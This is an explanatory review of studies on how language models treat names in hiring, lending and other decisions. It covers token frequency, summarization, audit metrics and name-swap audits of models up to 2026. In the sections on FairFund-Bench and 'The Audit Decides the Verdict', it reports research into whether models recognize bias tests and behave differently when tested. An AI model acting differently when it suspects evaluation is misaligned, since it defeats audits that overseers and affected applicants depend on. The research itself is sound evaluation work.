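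Some groups' first names appear much less often than others' in the text used to train language models. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in reconstructions of the training data for four models. One was BERT, an early Google language model trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They also checked whether each model kept a name whole or split it into pieces.

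| Names typical of | Median mentions in Wikipedia | Share that BERT keeps whole |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% |

The groups rank in the same order in both columns because BERT's fixed vocabulary has room only for common words. Sex matters at least as much as race here, since the typical Black man's name is more common than the typical white woman's.

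To test how a name's rarity affects its representation in a model, Wolfe and Caliskan put each name into the same 1,000 sentences, for example changing "I saw Taylor last week" to "I saw Latisha last week". In all four models, the representations of rare names varied less from one sentence to the next. The rest of the text may therefore have less influence on how a model represents someone with a rare name, although the experiment did not test any decisions. Wolfe and Caliskan attributed the smaller variation to overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts in their training data. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) later reported a coding error in one of the measurements, which removed part of the evidence for that explanation.

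The link between rarity and unpleasantness is also weaker than the paper's main result suggests. Among minority names in BERT, the correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49 with Caliskan's longer word lists but −0.02 with the shorter ones. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it was close to zero with both sets of lists.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the effect of race from the effect of the number of tokens in a name. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the correct answer should not depend on anyone's name. They inserted 686 names into the questions and recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words. With Nichelle in the question, for example, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

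Each name had a list of success rates, one for each word. If BERT treated two groups of names alike, guessing a name's group from its list would be right about half the time. For Black and white women's names that BERT keeps whole, the guesses were right every time. Names of the same race and sex that BERT splits into different numbers of pieces were also easy to tell apart. Both race and splitting therefore seemed to matter, though less in GPT-2 and in RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. The comparison did not control for how common the names were, so rarity could still explain part of the racial difference.

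An and Rudinger also retrained BERT on a larger set of questions in which names from every group appeared equally often. This did little to reduce the differences, which suggests that they came mainly from pretraining.

When researchers use embeddings to study people's attitudes, as van Loon and colleagues did, a penalty for rare names produces false findings. For a job applicant, the reason for a low score matters much less. If a model marks down rare names, and one group has more of them, the name meets Datta and colleagues' definition of a proxy whether or not the model has absorbed a stereotype. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy, because removing hostile text about a group from the training data would do little for a name that hardly appears there.

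### Famous people with the same name

Some differences in how models treat names have little to do with groups. In *What's in a Name?*, Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced names with others of the same kind and found that BERT-based models were surprisingly brittle on several tasks. A name can matter because it belongs to someone famous. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) asked language models to continue the phrase "Donald is a". The continuations differed substantially from those for other names and were often more negative than average. Changing a name could also change a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions.

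Donald Trump's fame affects predictions about people named Donald whatever their background, so the effect has no obvious link to a group. But fame could affect groups unequally. English text mentions many Donalds besides Trump, whereas some Arabic names, such as Osama, appear largely because of one notorious person. Shwartz and colleagues found signs that further pretraining on different text could reduce the effect.

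### Choosing between two names

BERT and GPT-2 are old models, and a more recent experiment suggests that splitting matters less than it did. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave five small models 30 sentences, each with a blank, and asked which of two names fitted better. One sentence was about someone going to a 20th high school reunion. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s, and the experiment collected 300,000 answers.

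The order of the names had the largest effect, followed by sex, age, popularity and race. Depending on the model, the first name was between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to be chosen as the second. The models also tended to prefer names that were female, older, more popular and more typical of white Americans. The number of pieces in a name made no visible difference.

The result for race is weak. The paper concludes that all the models lean toward whiter names, but in its regression only three of the five do, and the other two lean slightly the other way. The race coefficients range from −0.06 to 0.19 in log-odds, while those for order reach about 3. The researchers also designed the pairs to differ in age or sex, so the racial comparison relies on incidental differences. Choosing a name for a sentence is very different from judging an applicant, although an employer asking a model to pick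 between two candidates would face the same problem with order.

The preference for popular names suggests that rarity can count against a name even when splitting does not. But all five models date from 2024 and have fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the experiment does not show whether rarity has the same effect in the larger models of 2025 and 2026.

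### Summaries that depend on the name

Some employers use one language model to summarize applications and then have a person or another model judge the summaries. A name can influence the summary, and therefore the result, even if the summary omits the name. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Bias in the Tails* (2026).

They built 1,073 fictional résumés from anonymized job histories and standard task descriptions published by the US Department of Labor. They paired the résumés with real job advertisements and gave each résumé eight names in turn, one for each combination of sex and racial group (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Four models summarized every version: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three models with downloadable weights, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Each model did this twice, which showed how much the wording varied by chance. The models wrote 982,656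 summaries in total.

Each summary had four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The researchers told the models to refer to the applicant as "they" and leave out sensitive attributes. The models nearly always did so, omitting the first name from 99.6% of the summaries and surnames and gendered pronouns from all of them.

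The facts barely changed with the name. The first three sentences remained well supported by the résumé, and the kinds of work they described differed by less than 2% between groups. Average length differed by less than one word, and average sentiment by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The fourth sentence varied more. The researchers scored its subjectivity and its agency, meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes initiative. For each model, they set a threshold that only 5% of differences between two runs with the *same* name exceeded. Changing the name produced differences above this threshold about as often as chance would predict for GPT-4o-mini, but more often for the three open models. In one extreme case, Llama summarized the same résumé for a chief executive's job under two names. Under an Asian woman's name, the sentence described an ability to direct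 staff and scored 0.08 for agency. Under a Black man's name, it listed staff management and fiscal accountability and scored 0.90. An automatic classifier produced these scores, and a human recruiter might see much less difference.

To find out whether the wording affected hiring, the researchers had Gemma and GPT-4o-mini rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models saw the original résumé with its name, only the fourth sentence of Gemma's summary, or the full summary. The researchers compared the eight ratings, one per name, for each résumé and job. They also calculated a flip rate, the share of pairs of names where one version scored at least 6 and the other did not. If six of the eight versions reached that score, then 12 of the 28 pairs would count as flips, a rate of 43%.

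| Judge | What it saw | Average gap between highest and lowest rating | Cases with a gap of 2 points or more | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

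When the judges saw the résumé, their ratings showed a directional bias, with some groups consistently scoring higher than others. When they saw only the fourth sentence, the differences between groups disappeared or became negligible, but individual ratings varied more. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability. Suppose that changing the name on 100 applications raises 10 scores by two points and lowers another 10 by two points. The average stays the same, so an audit that compares group averages would miss the 20 scores that changed with the name.

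Nghiem and colleagues argue that summarizing turned one kind of bias into the other, but part of the result has a simpler explanation. The name appeared on the résumé but almost never in the summary, so the judges had little chance to favor a group directly. In effect, the summaries masked the names, and the bias in the judging step went away. The variation that had entered earlier, when the first model wrote the summary from a résumé with the name on it, remained because masking at the judging step comes too late to remove it.

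The instability was also modest in the more realistic setup, where the judge was given the full summary. Compared with the résumé, flip rates were slightly lower for GPT-4o-mini and slightly higher for Gemma. In the tenth of cases where agency in the fourth sentence varied most, however, 15.2% of full summaries led to gaps of two points or more, compared with 7.2% of résumés.

Much of the instability was not specific to names. Among the cases where a name swap caused a large change in the fourth sentence, 72% to 88% also changed a lot when the model ran again with the same name. The racial association of names still contributed something, since swaps between races were usually more likely to cause large changes than swaps within a race. The difference in the number of letters between two names had no effect.

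Nghiem and colleagues argue that it is unfair for a name to change someone's score even if no group loses on average, because the score should not depend on the name at all. They cite philosophical work arguing that arbitrary exclusion can be wrong even when it is not aimed at a group. But if the score would also change between two runs with the same name, hiding the name would solve only part of the problem. An employer could instead run each application twice and have a person review those with very different summaries. By the study's figures, this would catch roughly three-quarters of the cases most sensitive to a name swap, and the employer would not need to know anyone's race.

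## How leakage is measured, and how a test can mislead

In the summarizing experiment, changing the name moved some applicants' ratings by two points or more, while group averages hardly differed. Recoverability, name sensitivity and group gaps therefore need separate measures, and each can miss a problem that another detects.

### Predicting the group

To measure recoverability, a researcher gathers texts about people whose group they know, trains a classifier to predict the group, and tests it on texts it has not seen. The input can be the text itself or the numbers inside another model. In the second case researchers call the classifier a probe. The simplest score is accuracy:

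accuracy = people whose group the classifier gets right ÷ people tested

Accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the Indian household survey, for example, labelling everyone non-Muslim would have been 91% accurate. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "group A" score to a random member of group A than to a random member of group B, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the group sizes.

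A probe can also do well by memorizing. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes a check in which the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones and trains the probe again. Each word keeps its random label throughout, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing which word has which label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the resulting measure:

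selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a probe predicts religion from name embeddings with 90% accuracy, but also reaches 85% when a coin toss decides each name's label. Most of its success then comes from memorizing each name's label, and its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is only 5 points. Testing the probe on names absent from its training data also guards against mistaking memorization for leakage.

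A low score is hard to interpret too. As *Excess Separability* (2026) explains, a failed linear probe shows only that a weighted sum of the numbers at one point in the network does not reveal the property. A more complex probe, or one attached to another layer, might still find it.

A model may not use the information a probe finds in it, even when the probe's score is high and selective. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help because it never varied, yet a probe could tell past from present in new sentences about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In a separate comparison, the simplest model's probe accuracy fell from 84% to 60% when its embeddings started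 from random numbers. A hiring model built on pretrained embeddings could likewise carry information about religion or ethnicity without using it.

The training data can also change how much leaks. In their tweet experiment, Elazar and Goldberg first gave each race equal shares of the positive and negative tweets. When they made the shares unequal, so that race helped to predict sentiment, the probe's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. They tested the probe on balanced data, so it could not score well by inferring race from sentiment alone.

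### Swapping the name

Name sensitivity requires running the model at least twice on each text. Let f(x, a) be the model's score for text x with a name from group A, and f(x, b) its score for the same text with a name from group B. Two averages over all the texts are useful:

average change = average of [f(x, b) − f(x, a)]

average absolute change = average of |f(x, b) − f(x, a)|

The average change in score when the name is swapped shows whether the model favors one name overall. It can be zero even if every score changes, because increases and decreases cancel out. The average absolute change counts both as positive, so they add up, but it does not show which name the model favors. It also includes random variation, so a tester should compare it with the change between two runs with the same name.

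Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. They took 1,000 Reddit comments, replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial celebrities in turn, and scored the results for toxicity from 0 to 1. Averaged over the comments, no name raised the score by much more than 0.03 or lowered it by more than about 0.02. But within a single comment, the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring names averaged 0.107. This gap tends to grow with the number of names, so it can be compared between audits only if they use the same number.

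Small changes in a score matter most near a decision threshold. To count changed decisions, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the comments flagged as toxic before and after a swap:

label distance = 1 − (comments flagged both times ÷ comments flagged at least once)

The distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. A swap test that reports only probabilities would not show this variation. In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) drew on a survey of 146 papers on bias in language processing and classified 22 of the measures they found. All six measures based on swaps used probabilities, while 13 of the 16 that compared groups used final predictions. Two audits of the same model can therefore disagree because one measures shifts in probability and the other counts decisions.

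A swap test works only if the right answer stays the same after the swap. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that it can change. For example, "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". Names can cause a similar problem, since comparing someone to Hitler differs from comparing them to Gandhi. In a job application, the right answer usually does stay the same, but a swap can create an odd text, such as one about a Matthew who chairs his mosque's youth committee, and the model may react to the mismatch.

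The test also measures only the effect of the words that the tester changes. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained three models to predict people's occupations from online biographies. When they removed first names and swapped words such as "he" and "she", between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the model. This shows what the model would predict if the pronouns were swapped, but not if the person were of the other gender, because the rest of the biography might then differ as well. The same limit applies to tests for religion and ethnicity, because a name swap leaves the applicant's school, neighborhood and languages unchanged.

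### Comparing groups

Group gaps require real or realistic applicants from each group, with everything that tends to differ between them. The two most common measures are:

selection rate gap = P(selected | group A) − P(selected | group B)

true positive rate gap = P(selected | qualified, group A) − P(selected | qualified, group B)

A model satisfies demographic parity if it has no selection rate gap, and equal opportunity if it has no true positive rate gap. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity as an alternative to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They object that a lender can achieve demographic parity by approving qualified borrowers in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. Parity would also rule out a perfect predictor of repayment if the groups repaid at different rates. Equal opportunity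 allows the perfect predictor, but it depends on the records of who was qualified. If past managers unfairly marked down one group's work, the true positive rate will leave out the good workers they overlooked.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found a large true positive rate gap for surgeons. Their simplest model correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have seen a profession even more male than it is.

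With three or more groups, the size of the gap depends on how the groups are compared. Suppose a model selects 60% of group A, 60% of group B and 30% of group C, and the groups are equally large. The average difference between pairs of groups is 20 points, the largest difference is 30 points, and the average distance from the overall rate of 50% is about 13 points. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend choosing the comparison to fit the question, and reporting each group separately to show which groups are worse off.

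None of these figures shows why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can produce identical statistics for group, outcome and prediction even though the group affects the prediction in different ways, one of which might seem fair and the other unfair. To tell the two situations apart, researchers have to examine the model's internals, change its inputs or make assumptions about causes.

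### Two models with opposite faults

Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and each applicant's name reveals their group. In group A, 80 people live in the north of the city and 20 in the south. In group B, these numbers are reversed. For simplicity, assume that half of the applicants from each group in each area would repay a loan.

The *district model* ignores names. It approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south.

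The *name model* does not use districts. In each group, it approves 30 strong applications and refuses 30 weak ones whatever the name. The other 40 are borderline, 20 from employees and 20 from self-employed people. Of these, the model approves the employees and refuses the self-employed if the name is from group A, and does the opposite if the name is from group B.

With approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, the measures come out as follows:

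| Measure | District model | Name model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in guessing the group from the full application | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy in guessing the group from the verdict alone | 80% | 50% |
| Average change when the name changes | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute change when the name changes | 0 | 0.40 |
| Selection rate gap | 60 points | 0 |
| True positive rate gap | 60 points | 0 |

The district model passes the name-swap test completely, even though it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and people in the two districts repay equally often. Both group gaps reveal the problem. The name model has gaps of zero because it approves 50 people in each group. Only the average absolute change shows that a different name would reverse 40 of every 100 verdicts.

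A test that predicts an applicant's group from the full application cannot distinguish the two models. If the test uses only the model's decision, it detects leakage in the district model but misses it in the name model.

An auditor could still find the name model's fault by comparing groups among borderline employees, where it approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B. But the auditor would have to know to examine that category, whereas a swap test reveals the changed verdicts without that knowledge. The bail model from Uttar Pradesh had a milder version of this fault, since a Hindu name helped more often in murder cases and a Muslim name in dowry cases.

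### Which names, and how many

A swap test always compares particular names, and the tester wants to draw conclusions about groups. If a test uses one name per group, it cannot separate an effect of ethnicity from some peculiarity of the two names, such as a famous bearer. Running more texts does not help. If scores for names within a group have a standard deviation of s, and the test uses k names per group, the uncertainty that the choice of names adds to the comparison is:

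standard error from names = s × √(2 ÷ k)

Suppose s is 0.1 points on a five-point rating scale. The standard error is then 0.14 points with one name per group, 0.06 with five, and 0.03 with 20. A test with one name per group could not detect a real difference of 0.09 points between the groups, however many applications the tester ran.

The names should also differ only in the group they suggest, which is hard to arrange. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, concluded from five studies that such names also suggest class. Names can also sound foreign. In the 2021 surveys of 600 names, Crabtree and colleagues found that Americans were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen than someone with a white name. Asian surnames with English first names seemed less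 foreign than fully Asian names, so choosing "Emily" over a Chinese first name changes how foreign the name seems. Names also suggest age. Johfre tested perceptions of 228 American names and found that older-sounding names were much more likely to seem white than Black. Birth records did not solve the problem, because people's guesses about age matched the true average birth years poorly.

*An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, by Butler and Homola, defends using such names to signal race. It uses an audit with many aliases and detailed public records to test whether people respond to the race a name suggests or to something else. How much this distinction matters also depends on the purpose of the test. If a model marks down Lakisha because it associates the name with poverty, an applicant named Lakisha is still disadvantaged. The distinction matters when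 a researcher wants to explain why the model marks her down, or to predict whether it would also mark down a middle-class Black applicant named Emily.

Testers can reduce the problem by choosing names with known associations. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. But a model's associations may differ from those of human raters. Names chosen to signal national origin may also be poor signals of religion. For example, *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names* treats the Democratic Republic of Congo as one origin, though its ethnic groups differ in religion.

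Models can also treat rare names differently from common ones. Matching names on frequency removes this difference, but it may also remove part of what real applicants face if one group has more rare names. Sampling evenly from a list distorts the result in the other direction by giving rare names too much weight. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of 100 years of Israeli first names in which fewer than 3% of the names covered 91% of the people. An average over names can therefore be a poor estimate of the average over people.

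### Rating one at a time or ranking side by side

Hiring audits of language models have reported bias both for and against minority applicants, sometimes in the same model. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, suggests that the form of the question explains much of the disagreement. Lukk wrote 75 template requests for financial help with rent, medical bills or education, and combined them with names from Elder and Hayes's database to make 600 requests. Fourteen models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

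When the models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favored minorities. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions below white claimants. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions below, a difference that chance could explain, and Black claimants showed no difference. These effects are all small, but auditors could reach opposite conclusions about Asian claimants depending on whether they used only ratings or only rankings.

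The results depended more on how obvious the test was. In *transparent* sets, the requests were identical except for the names. The typical model gave every claimant the same amount in all of these sets. In *disguised* sets, each name came with a different story, and Lukk rotated the names so that each story was paired equally often with every racial group. The typical model split the money equally in only 2% of these sets, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

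Lukk suggests that models may recognize transparent sets as bias tests and adjust their behavior. They may also have learned from similar tests in training, or may be right to treat identical requests identically. Whatever the reason, the usual name swap is uninformative when a model receives both versions together. The gap in the disguised sets was still modest compared with the effect of the stories. For example, claimants whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than those who had caused their own need.

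### Does the reversal appear in hiring, lending and medicine?

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took 12 résumés, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, all without names, and gave each 40 combinations of first name and surname. The names covered white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, with five combinations for each of the eight groups. Five models from 2026 judged the named versions: Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, whose weights are public, and three closed models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Including additional checks, the study made 40,726 requests.

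Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. The rankings allowed ties because forcing a strict order on identical applications would produce arbitrary answers. As in Lukk's study, some sets were transparent and others disguised. Before collecting data, the researchers chose as their main test whether the hiring difference between Black and white applicants reversed between rating and disguised ranking.

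It did not. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). The interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so this test alone is largely inconclusive.

The researchers had also planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and of women with men, across three fields and three formats. With 36 tests at the usual 5% level, about two would look significant by chance even if no differences existed. They therefore applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. None of the 36 differences remained significant after the correction.

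A small advantage in ratings for Black applicants is still plausible. Their ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half of Lukk's figure, and both intervals excluded zero before the correction. In medical triage, the difference was 0.003. The advantage may depend on how the models are run, because the main tests switched off extended reasoning wherever possible. When two of the models repeated the hiring ratings with reasoning on, the advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

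### What the null result excludes

A study may find no difference because it is too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings and measuring how much of each they recovered.

| Planted disparity (standard deviations) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
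| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method reliably found the larger disparities. For the smaller ones, which are closer in size to the effects in dispute, its estimates were about right but the intervals included zero.

Equivalence tests gave stronger evidence. They check whether an effect is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, rather than whether it differs from zero, and they succeed if the whole 90% interval falls inside the margin. For ratings, the margin was Lukk's 0.090 points. In hiring, the interval for the advantage for Black applicants stayed below 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The intervals for lending and triage also fell below 0.090, so the study rules out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's in all three fields.

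For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions. The original sample was too small, so the researchers added 600 disguised sets of résumés after seeing the first result. Over all 750 sets, Black applicants ranked on average 0.008 positions better than white applicants, and the data ruled out a penalty larger than 0.052 positions.

That bound holds only for hiring. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking differences the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so it could have missed a penalty of 0.067 in either field. The bound also concerns Black applicants, whereas the 0.067 penalty in Lukk's study fell on Asian claimants. The study therefore does not rule out the penalty Lukk found, even in hiring.

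The disagreement may have other explanations. Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original requests on their five models and found differences in the same directions, though both intervals included zero. Something about the charity requests may matter, or the effect may appear only when the ranking has no ties. The study also used only 12 files per field, signaled race only through names, and did not test religion.

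### Position, recognition and a false alarm

The order of the candidates seemed to matter at least as much as their names. In disguised sets, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The interval for the difference between these two effects includes zero, so we can't conclude that position matters more than group. But an auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake a position effect of this size for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by putting each racial group in each position equally often.

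They also examined why models treat identical applications alike. In transparent sets, the models tied all the candidates every time. They did the same when the names all suggested one racial group and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties were not specific to race. This weakens the idea that models hide a racial preference when a test is obvious, but does not refute it. When the researchers showed the models their earlier requests and asked an open question about what the requests were for, the models described 89% of both kinds of set as tests of fairness or bias.

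How often models appeared to recognize the test depended on how they were asked. When they chose from a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, they picked that option for 70% of the disguised sets. But they also picked it for 74% of similar sets whose names all suggested the same group, which offered no racial comparison to recognize. When asked the open question, they identified only 2% of the disguised sets as fairness tests. The list had evidently suggested the answer. The disguise probably worked, although models may have had suspicions that they did not state when asked the open question.

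Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions for rating résumés, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. This happened because the schedule that matched names to résumés had assigned weaker résumés to the Black names. Under the original instructions, those résumés averaged 2.96 points, against 3.39 for the résumés with white names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same résumés, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01, and a new run with a balanced schedule gave 0.01.

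## Unequal treatment of ethnic names by language models

Most name-swap audits of language models imitate Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. They usually concern hiring in the United States and compare Black names with white ones, though some also include Hispanic and Asian names. Audits from 2024 produced conflicting results about which group models favor, while newer ones mostly find small differences or a slight preference for minority names.

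### The audits of 2024

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested a simple way to shortlist applicants with an embedding model. The model turns each résumé and job description into a list of numbers, and the software selects the résumés whose lists are closest to the job's. The researchers put names at the top of 554 real résumés, always with the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans share about equally. They checked whether the top 10% of résumés for each job contained equal numbers from each group, and repeated the test in nine occupations with three models, all based on Mistral-7B. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. When the test compared men's names, white names had the advantage every time.

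The 85.1% figure is a share of tests and doesn't measure the size of the advantage. With more than three million comparisons, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

The result also depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan chose. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, which matches the ratio between the two populations. When they used equally common names, the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The main test's names were meant to resemble those of real applicants, but they may exaggerate the difference in how common white and Black names are. In Wolfe and Caliskan's counts from Wikipedia, the median white woman's name was 3.8 times as common as the median Black woman's, and for men the ratio was 1.3.

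In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) gave models only a first name, usually a job title, and sometimes a phrase such as "somewhat qualified". They asked for an email telling the applicant the outcome without saying what it was, so the model had to decide. The researchers used 300 white, Black and Hispanic names and collected over two million emails from Mistral-7B, three sizes of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The acceptance rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. On the seven roles that every model covered, Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models. But Black women had the highest rate in three of the five, so the results don't fit a general preference for white names.

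Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, found a much clearer preference when they made models choose between people. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 a list of eight first names, one for each combination of sex and four racial groups, and said that the candidates had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose White women most often in 28 of 40 occupations and White men in another 10. For Llama 3, the figures were 26 and 5. GPT-3.5 did not choose Hispanic names most often for any occupation. The researchers also asked for salary recommendations based on biographies from which they had removed the pronouns and replaced the original name with a new one. The recommendations differed between groups by at most about 5%.

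In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues got the opposite result with fuller applications. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. They made eight versions of each, changing the name, the pronouns and other signs of race or sex, and asked eight models to rate them from 1 to 5. Most models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. In GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

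### A reversal between older and newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. They copied a field experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American companies. In that experiment, the callback rate at the same employer was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with white names than for those with Black names.

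Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black first and last name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave the models one applicant at a time, and the models output only "yes" or "no" on whether that person should get a phone interview.

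Let b be the number of pairs in which only the white applicant got a callback, and c the number in which only the Black applicant did. Two figures summarize the results:

gap = (b − c) ÷ number of pairs

changed pairs = (b + c) ÷ number of pairs

For GPT-3.5, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was therefore 510 ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 points in favor of white names, and the two applicants got different answers in 5.8% of pairs. The table gives both figures for all the models. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 a year too early, which the table corrects.)

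| Model | Released | Callback rate | Gap, white minus Black (points) | 95% interval | Changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to 0.02 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 | 3.7% |
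| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to 0.27 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 | 4.1% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 | 5.6% |
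| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to 0.21 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% |

Of the 14 models tested, only GPT-3.5 significantly favored white names. Nine significantly favored Black names, although the results for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other four showed no clear difference.

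GPT-3.5's gap is larger than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers. But the model gave callbacks to 91% of applicants, so white applicants got only about 2% more callbacks than Black applicants, compared with 50% more in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The difference is easier to see in the rejection rates, which were about 10% for Black applicants and 8% for white applicants.

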